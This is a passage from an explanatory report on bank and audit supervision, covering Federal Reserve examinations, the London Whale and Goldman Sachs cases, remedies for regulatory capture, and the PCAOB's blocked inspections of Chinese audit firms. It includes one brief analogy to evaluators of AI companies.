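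When something worries examiners, they can look more closely, informally or through a targeted examination. For an examination, they send the bank a letter announcing it and requesting information, and they list their questions in an internal memo. They then test the bank's practices against its own policies, industry standards or its peers' practices, sometimes by checking individual transactions. Finally, they present their findings at a meeting and send a formal report.

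Teams also compare banks with one another, which the Fed calls horizontal reviews. The annual review of capital plans covered 33 companies in 2016, and the Fed could restrict a company's dividends if it objected to the plan. By comparing banks, examiners can see that one is doing something unusual even if its own managers think it normal.

The year's findings feed into a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The team proposes the rating and a committee of officials from across the Fed approves it. A poor rating can prevent a bank from merging or opening branches. In 2019 the Fed stopped using this scale for holding companies that have at least $100 billion in assets. It now judges whether they broadly meet its expectations on capital, liquidity (ready access to cash) and governance.

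Examiners can demand corrections at any time. The table shows how many demands and orders were issued to the largest companies the New York Fed supervises between January 2011 and November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Action | What it involves | Usually public? | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The bank must fix a problem within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must fix a serious or repeated problem at once | No | 160 |
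| Memorandum of understanding or 4(m) agreement | The bank agrees to fix several problems or a failure of capital or management, often under restrictions | No | 20 |
| Formal enforcement action | The bank faces a binding agreement or order, with possible fines or limits on growth | Yes | 20 |

About 97 per cent of these actions were the two milder kinds of demand, which outsiders normally don't see. Banks took an average of 1.4 years to resolve the matters requiring attention that examiners had closed by November 2014. Another 660 were still open, or about 55 per company if spread evenly across twelve companies.

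### Why examiners can still be the weaker side

Teams averaging about 20 people, including specialists, watched companies as large as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, which each had more than 200,000 employees in 2014. The Fed reported spending $1.84 billion on supervision in 2019 (cited in Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Supervision as Information Production*). JPMorgan alone made a profit of about $36 billion that year.

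Nearly everything examiners read comes from the bank. Its managers decide which risks to measure, how to value a trade that has no market price, and what to report to the board. The Fed leaves the bank responsible for identifying its own risks, and examiners check that its methods for doing so are good. Examiners can demand any document they know exists, but they cannot demand an analysis that nobody at the bank has done. Eisenbach and colleagues report that teams receive so much material that they read regular reports mainly for changes, which probably makes a long-standing risk easier to miss than a new one.

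An examiner who understands a bank's trading models can also earn more at the bank than at the Fed, and may not want to antagonise a future employer. Examiners who spend years with the same managers may come to see problems as the managers do. An outside review led by David Beim warned the New York Fed about this form of regulatory capture in 2009.

The Fed limits examiners to five years on one bank, with some exceptions. The New York Fed's senior officers assigned to the largest companies it supervises had stayed an average of only 2.3 years since 2000. Frequent rotation protects their independence, but each new officer has to learn a very complicated company from people who already know it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has no rotation requirement for the case managers on its supervisory teams. The Government Accountability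 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised the lack of a requirement again in June 2026, according to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026).

The New York Fed also began moving its teams out of the banks, partly to make them more independent. The teams spent about 55 per cent of their hours on site in 2014, down from roughly 90 per cent in the previous decade. Remote access to the banks' systems had made the move easier, and examiners could share information more readily when they worked together at the New York Fed.

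A bank that dislikes its examiners' conclusions can complain to their superiors or to politicians. Congress does not set the Fed's budget, so it cannot use the budget to apply pressure, but the president nominates the vice chair for supervision and the Senate confirms the nominee. Politicians can also press for tougher supervision. A letter to the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, on the Senate Banking Committee's website raised concerns about cuts to supervisory staff.

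The most severe penalties may be too damaging to use. Closing one of the largest banks could harm its depositors, its borrowers and other banks. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges could hurt the economy. The Fed can impose strong penalties that let a bank stay open. From 2018 to 2025, it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after the bank opened accounts that customers never requested. But such a sanction depends on officials in Washington as well as the examiners who find the problem.

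### Evidence that presence yields information

There is little reason to station examiners inside a bank unless they learn more than investors can read in its accounts. Beyhaghi and colleagues, four economists at the Fed, tested whether they do, using the confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023.

They first predicted each rating from the bank's previous rating and its financial reports, adding share-price data for listed banks. They then measured how far the examiner had departed from the prediction:

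deviation = actual rating − predicted rating, rounded to the nearest whole number

If the model predicts 1.8, which rounds to 2, and the examiner gives a 3, the deviation is +1, meaning the examiner was one grade tougher than predicted.

The predictions explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings. An outsider could explain less, because the model includes the previous rating, which is confidential and already reflects what earlier examiners learned. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent may reflect private information, but also the examiner's judgment or error.

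To separate information from judgment, Beyhaghi and colleagues compared examinations in which examiners had more or less opportunity to learn something private. The average deviation, ignoring its direction, was 0.219 grades. If no rating was more than one grade off, examiners departed from the prediction in about 22 examinations out of 100. They departed from it less often in three situations:

- When the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank, the average deviation was 0.033 grades smaller than when it was within 25 miles.
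- When the examination took place off site, it was 0.027 grades smaller.
- When the bank's shares were publicly traded, it was 0.042 grades smaller.

Distance and off-site work together reduced the deviation by about 0.07 grades, or a third of the average. Working off site made little difference at listed banks. These results are consistent with examiners picking up private information on site, and having less to add when investors and analysts are already watching the bank.

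The distance effect could instead arise because supervisors sent nearby examiners to banks they already suspected. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that among banks whose examiner had changed, greater distance was still associated with smaller deviations, although the effect of off-site work weakened. Neither an off-site previous examination nor a later change of examiner or location predicted the current deviation. These checks make selection a less likely explanation for the distance effect, but they weaken the evidence on off-site work.

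The deviations also predicted what banks did next. After a rating one grade tougher than expected, a bank's assets were 5.9 per cent lower, its lending was 2.1 percentage points lower, and its capital ratios were 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. These effects persisted after the economists allowed for some examiners being consistently tougher than others. After unexpectedly lenient ratings, bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent.

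This shows that ratings influence banks, but it is weaker evidence that the examiners were right, because a poor rating can restrict a bank's growth even if it is mistaken. Bad loans rose after lenient examinations, which suggests that some examiners missed problems or that the banks then took more risk. If the lenient examiners had found hidden strengths, bad loans should have fallen.

Ratings also depended on who examined the bank and when. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted at other banks was about a quarter of a grade tougher than predicted at the next one. Ratings were most lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, averaging 0.28 grades below the prediction, and toughest in 2014, averaging 0.08 above it. They were lenient again before several banks failed in 2023. The economists say part of this swing may come from using one model for both good and bad years.

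The study provides less evidence about the largest banks, where examiners are most likely to be resident. Nearly all of those banks are publicly listed, so working on site should matter less, and the 10 to 15 largest drop out of the sample in 2019, when their numerical ratings end. The best evidence for the value of having examiners on site therefore comes from smaller, private banks, about which the public knows little.

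### The Federal Reserve's changes since 2025

Michelle Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025 and began to shrink and redirect its supervision of banks. In October she told staff that the Board's supervision division would fall from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The supervision cuts were to come mainly from departures, retirements and voluntary incentives. Banking Dive reported that the Fed planned to cut its overall workforce by only 10 per cent.

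The cuts apply to the Board's staff in Washington. They do not directly reduce the teams at the banks, which work for the Reserve Banks. But the Board sets examination policy, and its staff work with the Reserve Banks on formal enforcement actions, so a smaller staff could slow the response to what examiners find.

*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) gave examiners new instructions on 29 October. They were to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and documentation that posed no such risk. When a bank said it had fixed a problem, examiners were to rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm it, provided they had rated those auditors satisfactory. They were to close their demand for a fix without waiting to see whether the fix lasted, and check on that afterwards. Comparisons across large banks were to stop unless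 a senior official found a particular one worth its cost.

Bowman described the approach as sharpening the Fed's focus rather than narrowing it, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Information Regarding Enhancements To Bank Supervision* (2025). Her argument has some merit, because a bank with 55 open demands may spend more effort on paperwork for the minor ones than on the few that could make it fail. Examiners also had to explain each problem clearly enough for the bank to know what would count as a satisfactory fix.

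Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor in the role, argued that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to respond quickly and forcefully. He said the Fed had needed almost a decade to build up its supervisory capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). Former regulators quoted in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* warned that losing staff could make the division less efficient.

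The instructions also make examiners more dependent on the bank. Internal auditors are bank employees, so relying on them means accepting the bank's word on whether it has done what examiners asked. Comparisons across banks are one of the few ways to check a bank's claims about itself against outside evidence. Poor procedures sometimes matter before any financial loss appears, as with the JPMorgan trades that lost about $6 billion in the 2012 London Whale affair.

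*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced these instructions in April. To issue a demand on safety grounds, examiners must now find that a problem has caused significant harm to the bank's finances, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank left it alone. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires abnormal harm or an abnormal probability of it, meaning one that is either significant or substantially higher than normal. The vice chair can grant exceptions. If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will normally make only a non-binding observation.

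The Fed has not set a numerical threshold for a significant probability, but it gives two examples of significant harm. One is a loss that leaves the bank below the "well capitalized" standard, even if the bank falls short only when its assets are counted at current value. The other is a large, rapid outflow of cash. Clear tests could help an examiner defend a demand that a bank disputes. They are harder to apply to weak management or a badly designed risk model, where the examiner may not be able to estimate a loss until it happens.

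Guynn and Williams also encourage banks to report examiners who fail to follow the principles to the head of supervision at the local Reserve Bank or to an official in Washington. Reporting could stop examiners from pursuing trivial complaints, but it also gives banks a new way to pressure examiners whose demands they dislike. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the principles on balance favour the banks.

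The argument over these changes now centres on Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its examiners had access, and the Fed's own review that year, led by Barr, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times the average for its peers. The review blamed weaker rules and a less assertive approach to supervision.

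Bowman commissioned a new outside review and announced its initial findings in September 2026. Risk.net's *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) reports that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before SVB collapsed. The review blamed a culture of risk aversion and unclear responsibility for decisions, and rejected deregulation as a cause, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Some observers had doubted beforehand that the inquiry would be apolitical, according to *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026). The sponsors of both reviews had a stake in the findings, since Barr wanted tougher supervision and Bowman was already changing supervision in the direction the second review supports. Both reviews nevertheless found that the Fed knew about serious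 problems and acted too slowly.

In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would regroup the supervisory work of the twelve Reserve Banks into five regions, each under one leader. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that she also planned to raise the size at which banks face stricter rules. According to 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bowman criticised the Fed's many committees for letting officials avoid responsibility and leaving examiners little incentive to act promptly. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* reports that she again cited the review to support the restructuring in testimony published on 30 November.

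Putting one person in charge of each region may well speed up decisions. The review gives less support to the staff cuts and the higher bar for demands, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had found problems but failed to press the bank to fix them. Examiners who were already reluctant to confront a bank must now show a significant probability of harm first, and they know the bank can report a breach of the new principles to their superiors.

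## JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs: what examiners were not shown or did not press

JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades that two federal agencies had a legal right to examine at any time. The bank withheld information about the trades, and examiners overlooked much of what they did receive. The dispute over Goldman Sachs in the same period was about whether New York Fed officials softened their own examiners' findings.

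### How the London Whale trades grew

The JPMorgan trades came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The office put most of the money into safe securities, and this portfolio grew from $70 billion to $350 billion after 2008. From 2006 the office also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a company defaults. JPMorgan described these trades, known as the synthetic credit portfolio, as a hedge against losses on its loans and investments.

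In early 2012 the bank wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders could have sold risky contracts, but they bought more contracts that paid off in the opposite direction, hoping the two sets would cancel out. The portfolio tripled in three months, and one position grew to more than half the market for that product, so JPMorgan could hardly sell it without driving the price down. Journalists nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale.

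The loss never threatened the bank, which still earned $21.3 billion that year, but both of its main supervisors had reason to watch the trades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the national bank, whose London branch made them. The Fed supervised the parent company and was also responsible for examining the group of subsidiaries to which JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office transferred the risk.

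The table combines two investigations' accounts of what happened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in 2013. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), by the Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined the New York Fed's role. Portfolio sizes are net notional values, meaning the face value of the debt covered after subtracting opposing positions.

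| Date | The trading office | The supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2008 | Starts betting on defaults by weaker companies | The New York Fed plans a review of the office's trading, then settles for routine monitoring |
| August 2009 | Is on its way to $1 billion in revenue from credit derivatives that year | A Fed team comparing several banks recommends a full examination, which never happens |
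| September–December 2010 | Has shrunk the portfolio | The New York Fed team recommends an examination of the office's governance and risk management, which never happens |
| First half of 2011 | Expands the portfolio rapidly from $4 billion and exceeds its stress limits eight times | The OCC receives reports of the breaches and does not follow them up |
| July 2011 | Continues trading | The New York Fed replaces nearly all of its JPMorgan team |
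| Late 2011 | Gains about $400 million when American Airlines goes bankrupt; the portfolio reaches $51 billion | The OCC learns of the gain but does not ask what trades produced it |
| January 2012 | Exceeds a risk limit, then adopts a new model that halves its measured risk | The OCC receives reports of both and does not inquire |
| February–March 2012 | Expands the portfolio to $157 billion | The OCC does not notice that the bank has left the office's results out of regular reports |
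| 6 April 2012 | Appears in press reports about its huge positions | Fed staff learn how significant the trades are from the news; the OCC starts asking questions |
| 10 May 2012 | JPMorgan discloses losses of about $2 billion | The OCC has known of the problem for only a few days |

### Examinations the New York Fed dropped

The Federal Reserve OIG credited the New York Fed with recognising that the office was risky, but the New York Fed lacked the staff to act on everything it had noticed. During the financial crisis it had to build new teams for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and help banks that were close to failing. JPMorgan was healthier than its peers, so its supervisors struggled to justify asking for more people.

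After the 2009 recommendation, the team also relied on a review of the office by JPMorgan's internal auditors. The Federal Reserve OIG thought the team relied on them too much. The Fed's October 2025 instructions created a similar dependence on internal auditors at a later stage of supervision.

The New York Fed then lost most of its knowledge of the office in the 2011 reorganisation. Only two people stayed on the JPMorgan team, and neither had worked on the office's governance or trading risks. The new team had about six weeks to take over, although its predecessors remained available for questions. A senior OCC examiner said it took about 18 months to get to know JPMorgan, even after joining an experienced team.

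The new team spent much of its first winter on the annual review of bank capital, which was a reasonable use of its time. Interviewees pointed out that the review had shown JPMorgan could survive losses about four and a half times as large as those it later suffered. But the review tested whether the bank could absorb losses, so examiners could not use it to identify which traders were about to cause them.

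The New York Fed could have asked the OCC to look at the office instead. Some New York Fed staff described OCC examiners as territorial, and several recalled that the OCC had refused to let them join one of its examinations of the office. New York Fed staff still believed the OCC was covering the risks well enough, but they had never told the OCC why they wanted their own examinations, and the OCC was concentrating on the much larger portfolio of safe securities.

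The Federal Reserve OIG would not predict that any of the missed examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the losses. An examination in 2010 would have come before the 2012 trades, but it might have found that the office's risk limits were too broad, a fault that JPMorgan's management later acknowledged. The bank then added 25 detailed limits for the credit portfolio.

The inspector general also had some trouble gaining access. It asked to interview New York Fed employees in June 2012, but the New York Fed proposed, at the employees' request, that its lawyers attend. The two sides agreed that a private law firm would represent the employees, and the interviews began in May 2013. The inspector general interviewed nobody from JPMorgan, because the evaluation was about the supervisors.

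### What JPMorgan did not tell its examiners

The Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan never told the OCC that the credit portfolio had grown more than tenfold in 2011. In February and March 2012, when the bank's Chief Investment Office was losing money, the bank left that office's results out of its standard reports. The OCC asked for them only after the press reported on the portfolio in April.

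The reported profit figures were unreliable, and an examiner who read them would have seen only part of the office's losses. A credit derivative often has no single market price, only a range between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. The office had normally valued its contracts near the middle of that range, but early in 2012 the traders began choosing more favourable prices. By 16 March they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, while midpoint prices would have put it at about $593 million.

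JPMorgan first answered the OCC's questions in April with general assurances and limited data. On 13 April its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the press coverage a "tempest in a teapot". The chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told investors that regulators regularly received information about the positions. The subcommittee found that this was untrue. When the OCC later asked for detailed daily figures, the bank resisted and delayed.

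Dimon had earlier stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures from a different JPMorgan division, the investment bank, for about two weeks because he thought the OCC was receiving too much information. The reports resumed, but a bank that can't lawfully refuse examiners can still make them ask repeatedly for what they need.

In September 2013 the Fed fined JPMorgan $200 million. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to Pay $200 Million for Oversight*, the bank had failed to properly inform its own directors and the Fed about weaknesses in risk management that its managers had already identified. The fine was less than 1 per cent of the bank's 2012 profit. Penalties from other American and British regulators brought that month's total to about $920 million, or roughly 4 per cent of that profit. Regulators imposed the penalties only after the trading losses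 were public, so the bank's managers might reasonably have expected no penalty if the trades had recovered.

### Warnings the examiners had and did not use

Even so, the OCC knew enough to start asking questions almost a year before the losses became public. It knew about the $400 million gain on American Airlines, and that the office kept exceeding its stress limits, which cap the losses a portfolio could suffer in a severe market shock. OCC staff later called the position behind the gain "pretty risky", because it would have expired worthless if the airline had gone bankrupt three weeks later than it did. An unexplained gain of that size is evidence of a large bet, although supervisors tend to investigate losses.

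In January 2012 the OCC received an even clearer warning. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a given probability. It then changed the model, which halved the estimate even though the portfolio was growing. An examiner would have needed expertise to judge the new model, but not to ask why the measured risk had fallen just after a breach or to notice that a regular report had stopped including the office's results.

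The New York Fed also had trouble turning information into questions. Its routine monitoring covered the office, but several employees did not know what they were supposed to produce from it. One told the Federal Reserve OIG that continuous monitoring could "mean 20 different things to 20 different people". One employee held much of the team's knowledge about the office, and colleagues kept referring the investigators to that person.

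Examiners who did raise concerns met resistance. After a 2010 examination, the OCC wanted the office to document its investment decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the office, complained to the OCC's lead capital markets examiner for 45 minutes and said there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. The losses later prompted a Treasury OIG audit, *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities*.

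JPMorgan's concealment makes the examiners' mistakes more understandable, but it doesn't excuse most of them. The bank began leaving results out of its reports only in February 2012. By then the portfolio had reached $51 billion, and the OCC had received the 2011 warnings. If the OCC had followed up on the first breaches, it could have discovered the growth in time to stop the trades.

### David Beim's review of the New York Fed

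Three years before the JPMorgan losses, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why the New York Fed had failed to prevent the financial crisis. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim received unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created, released his report in 2011.

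Beim and his team interviewed dozens of employees and found that the greatest obstacle to supervising the largest banks was the New York Fed's own culture. Staff deferred too much to banks, partly because they assumed that the banks understood and could manage their own risks. One employee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and some waited to learn what a manager thought before giving an opinion.

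Regulatory capture occurs when an inspector comes to serve the interests of those it inspects. Long familiarity with a bank's managers can be enough to cause it, even without bribery or the promise of a job.

The New York Fed's procedures made this worse. Examiners had to take their findings through layers of vetting, where managers and colleagues sought a consensus. Each compromise tended to remove an issue or weaken a demand. A bank could therefore receive a mild letter about a problem the examiner who found it considered serious, and no single official was responsible for the change.

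Beim relied on interviews in which people explained a disaster after it had happened. He did not compare draft findings with their final versions to measure how much vetting had weakened them, and some vetting is necessary because examiners can be wrong. The criticism is still fairly strong evidence, because it came from the New York Fed's own employees, who had little to gain by embarrassing their employer in a report they expected to stay secret.

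Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so. The New York Fed hired more specialists over the next two years, including Carmen Segarra.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in bank compliance for more than a decade, joined the New York Fed in October 2011. She examined how Goldman Sachs complied with its legal obligations, including how it handled conflicts of interest. One deal that had drawn attention was the sale of El Paso, an energy company, to its rival Kinder Morgan. Goldman advised El Paso while owning about 19 per cent of Kinder Morgan, so it stood to gain as a shareholder if its client sold for too little.

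In 2008 the Fed issued guidance that large banks should manage compliance across the whole company. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met this standard. Goldman replied that it had a comprehensive approach, and could point to a general statement in its code of conduct and to procedures in its separate businesses. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's Goldman team, thought the bank plainly had a policy, even if examiners could criticise its quality.

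Part of the dispute was over wording. A finding that Goldman had no policy was harsher than a finding that its policy was inadequate, and Goldman could answer it by producing a document, so Silva had a legitimate reason to question it. Segarra believed he was asking her to abandon a professional judgment supported by evidence. She refused to change it, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months there.

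She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in September 2014. In one, Silva pressed her to drop the claim that Goldman had no policy.

Other recordings concerned a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. For a fee of about $40 million, Goldman would temporarily hold shares in Santander's Brazilian business, which helped Santander appear to have more capital when European regulators were demanding it. Silva considered the deal legal but shady. The contract called for Goldman to notify the New York Fed and obtain its non-objection, and examiners wanted to know why Goldman had not done so before completing the deal.

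The New York Fed's examiners planned to question Goldman firmly about a deal, but they were tentative when they met its executives. Afterwards, one New York Fed employee worried about discouraging the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Goldman was legally required to give examiners information, but the employee spoke as if the bank were doing them a favour and might stop. An AI evaluator who needs a company's permission to work has much more reason to fear that the company will disclose less.

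The New York Fed categorically rejected the criticism of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley said a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. On that view, the New York Fed's main job was to keep banks safe, and it could reasonably raise a questionable deal with a bank without treating the bank as a suspect.

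Segarra sued in 2013, claiming that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change her finding. A federal judge threw out the case in April 2014. The whistleblower law she relied on protects bank examiners who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the 2008 guidance was neither. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. No court decided whether her finding was right or whether the New York Fed fired her over it.

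The recordings cover a small part of seven months' work, Segarra chose when to record, and they can't establish why the New York Fed dismissed her. But they capture examiners hesitating in front of a bank, which Beim's interviewees had only described from memory. Segarra made them after the New York Fed had received Beim's advice, so hiring outspoken specialists had evidently not been enough to change how the team worked.

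### Remedies for regulatory capture

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the defences against capture at both of JPMorgan's main supervisors. It concluded in 2017 that the Fed could reduce threats to its independence by implementing its existing policies better, and in 2019 that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks. Such reviews can establish whether an agency has sensible rules and follows them, but they do not measure whether examiners become tougher or more accurate as a result.

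The JPMorgan case shows how much rotating examiners between banks can weaken supervision. If an examiner needs 18 months to understand a bank, and senior officers stay for 2.3 years, the average at the New York Fed, an officer new to the bank has less than a year of well-informed work before leaving. In 2011, the New York Fed made the mistake of replacing almost everyone at once. One official suggested staggering departures so that some members of the old team could work alongside the new one for longer.

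Putting disagreements in writing would address the vetting that Beim criticised. If Segarra and Silva could not agree, a written dissent would have let the committee above them read both arguments. But a formal channel for dissent does little for examiners who expect to suffer for using it. Soon after ProPublica released the recordings, the Fed began reviewing whether senior officials heard about differing views among examiners. Its inspector general reported in 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views varied between Reserve Banks and depended partly on how their leaders behaved.

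Agencies can also record decisions to drop work. After the JPMorgan losses, the Fed introduced a system that generally requires staff to explain why they cancelled a planned examination. The requirement covers only work in an approved supervisory plan, so it would not have applied to the examination recommended in 2009, which the New York Fed never added to its plans.

Cooling-off periods limit the jobs examiners may take after leaving. A 2004 federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank if they had primary responsibility for it during at least two months of their last year in government. In 2016 the Fed extended this restriction to deputies and some team leaders. Most examiners can still join a bank they have supervised.

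Even a specific restriction can fail if the new employer ignores it. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed for Goldman in 2014 on the understanding that he would not work on matters involving a bank he had supervised. Goldman assigned him to work involving that bank anyway, and he obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. New York State's financial regulator fined Goldman $50 million in 2015.

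Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the revolving-door theory, in which examiners go easy on banks to win jobs. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for private employers when enforcement was intense. This suggests that banks were paying for people who understood demanding rules, rather than rewarding leniency. The study doesn't rule out favours in individual cases, and it did not test whether cooling-off periods work.

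Conflict checks cover interests an examiner already has, such as shares in a bank, a relative who works there or a previous job. Federal law makes it a crime for examiners to accept most loans from banks they examine, with exceptions for ordinary credit cards and home mortgages. Such checks are cheap and catch obvious problems. They would not have changed much in the meetings Segarra recorded, where examiners' hesitation seems to have come from working habits and a fear of losing information.

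The best evidence supports having a second, independent inspector. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule determined who examined a bank, differences in ratings were unlikely to reflect differences in the banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider, banks failed more often and had more problem loans, so the state supervisors' leniency appears to have delayed fixes to the banks' problems. The economists attributed the leniency more to concern for the local economy and differences in resources than to supervisors' hopes of getting a job at a bank.

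These banks were mostly smaller than JPMorgan or Goldman. A second inspector helps only if the two do separate work and compare what they find. JPMorgan had two inspectors, the New York Fed and the OCC, but the Fed assumed the OCC was watching the trading office when the OCC was watching a different portfolio.

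## American audit inspectors and the Chinese firms closed to them

For more than a decade, the American audit regulator had a legal right to inspect the Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York, but Chinese authorities blocked the inspections. They let the inspectors in in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban trading in the companies' shares. The regulator's powers over the firms were much the same as before.

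### What the PCAOB inspects

A listed company pays an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and the firm keeps work papers that record what it tested and what evidence it found. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, supervises the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation. PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the work papers and question the auditors. *15 USC 7214* requires them to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years.

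Foreign companies can also list their shares in the United States, and their auditors are often in their own countries. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a September 2025 speech, PCAOB board member George Botic quoted the Senate's reason for covering these auditors, that exempting them would leave "a significant loophole in the protection offered U.S. investors". Congress also requires foreign audit firms to produce their work papers when the PCAOB or the SEC asks for them. Gary Gensler (2022), then the SEC's chair, wrote in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* that more than 50 jurisdictions had complied with the inspection requirement and only mainland China and Hong Kong had not.

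### How China kept inspectors out

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's Chinese counterpart, limited American regulators' access to audit documents, citing national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese law also requires companies to keep records of their Chinese business in the country and restricts auditors from sending their own papers abroad, according to American regulators quoted in Mondaq's *Integrity of Financial Reporting and Foreign Issuers*. Weaver's *PCAOB Says Its Rules Override Chinese Regulations* reports that Chinese officials also feared foreign inspections would infringe on China's sovereignty.

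The accounting firms could not obey both governments. Conventus Law (2017) explained that a firm that refused the PCAOB's requests could lose its American registration, while one that handed over papers risked severe penalties in China. In Hong Kong, the Chinese restrictions applied to firms' work on mainland business.

In the early 2010s, accounting scandals at Chinese companies listed in the United States cost investors billions of dollars. Secrecy laws deterred auditors from giving documents to the American regulators investigating them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China deal on audit inspections runs into snags*. In 2012, the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding documents. A judge ordered four of them suspended for six months in 2014, but the suspension never took effect, and the firms settled the next year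 for $500,000 each.

Negotiation achieved little more. The PCAOB signed a memorandum of understanding with Chinese authorities in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but soon judged that China was not allowing enough access. In December 2018 the leaders of the SEC and the PCAOB said they had "not yet made satisfactory progress", according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC* (2018).

The CSRC itself later weakened the secrecy argument. When it agreed to inspections in 2022, it said that audit work papers "generally do not contain state secrets", as CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) reported. The papers of a state oil company might contain some, but that would justify withholding a few documents, not closing every firm to inspectors. Sovereignty better explains a blanket refusal, because a foreign agency's inspection raises that objection whatever the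 papers contain.

### A count of years that ends in a trading ban

Congress responded with the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020), which works as follows:

1. The PCAOB considers at least once a year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating accounting firms. It can make a finding about one firm or about every firm headquartered in a jurisdiction, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* explains.
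2. The SEC identifies the listed companies whose annual reports those firms audited.
3. An identified company must disclose whether a government owns or controls it and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board.
4. If the SEC identified a company three years in a row, the original Act required it to ban trading in that company's shares in the United States.

The SEC could settle its 2012 case cheaply, but the Act requires it to impose the ban once the count is complete. The penalty also falls on the listed companies instead of the accounting firms, which puts pressure on the Chinese government because it wants those companies to be able to raise money abroad. A company can escape the ban by hiring an auditor the PCAOB can inspect.

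Because the years must be consecutive, a government could have blocked inspections in two years out of every three without triggering a ban. Congress narrowed this gap by cutting the count to two years in a law signed on 29 December 2022, according to the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* page. A government can now block inspections in only one year out of two without triggering a ban. The SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* adds that obstruction by any foreign authority now counts, even if the accounting firm is in another jurisdiction.

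### From the 2021 finding to the first inspections

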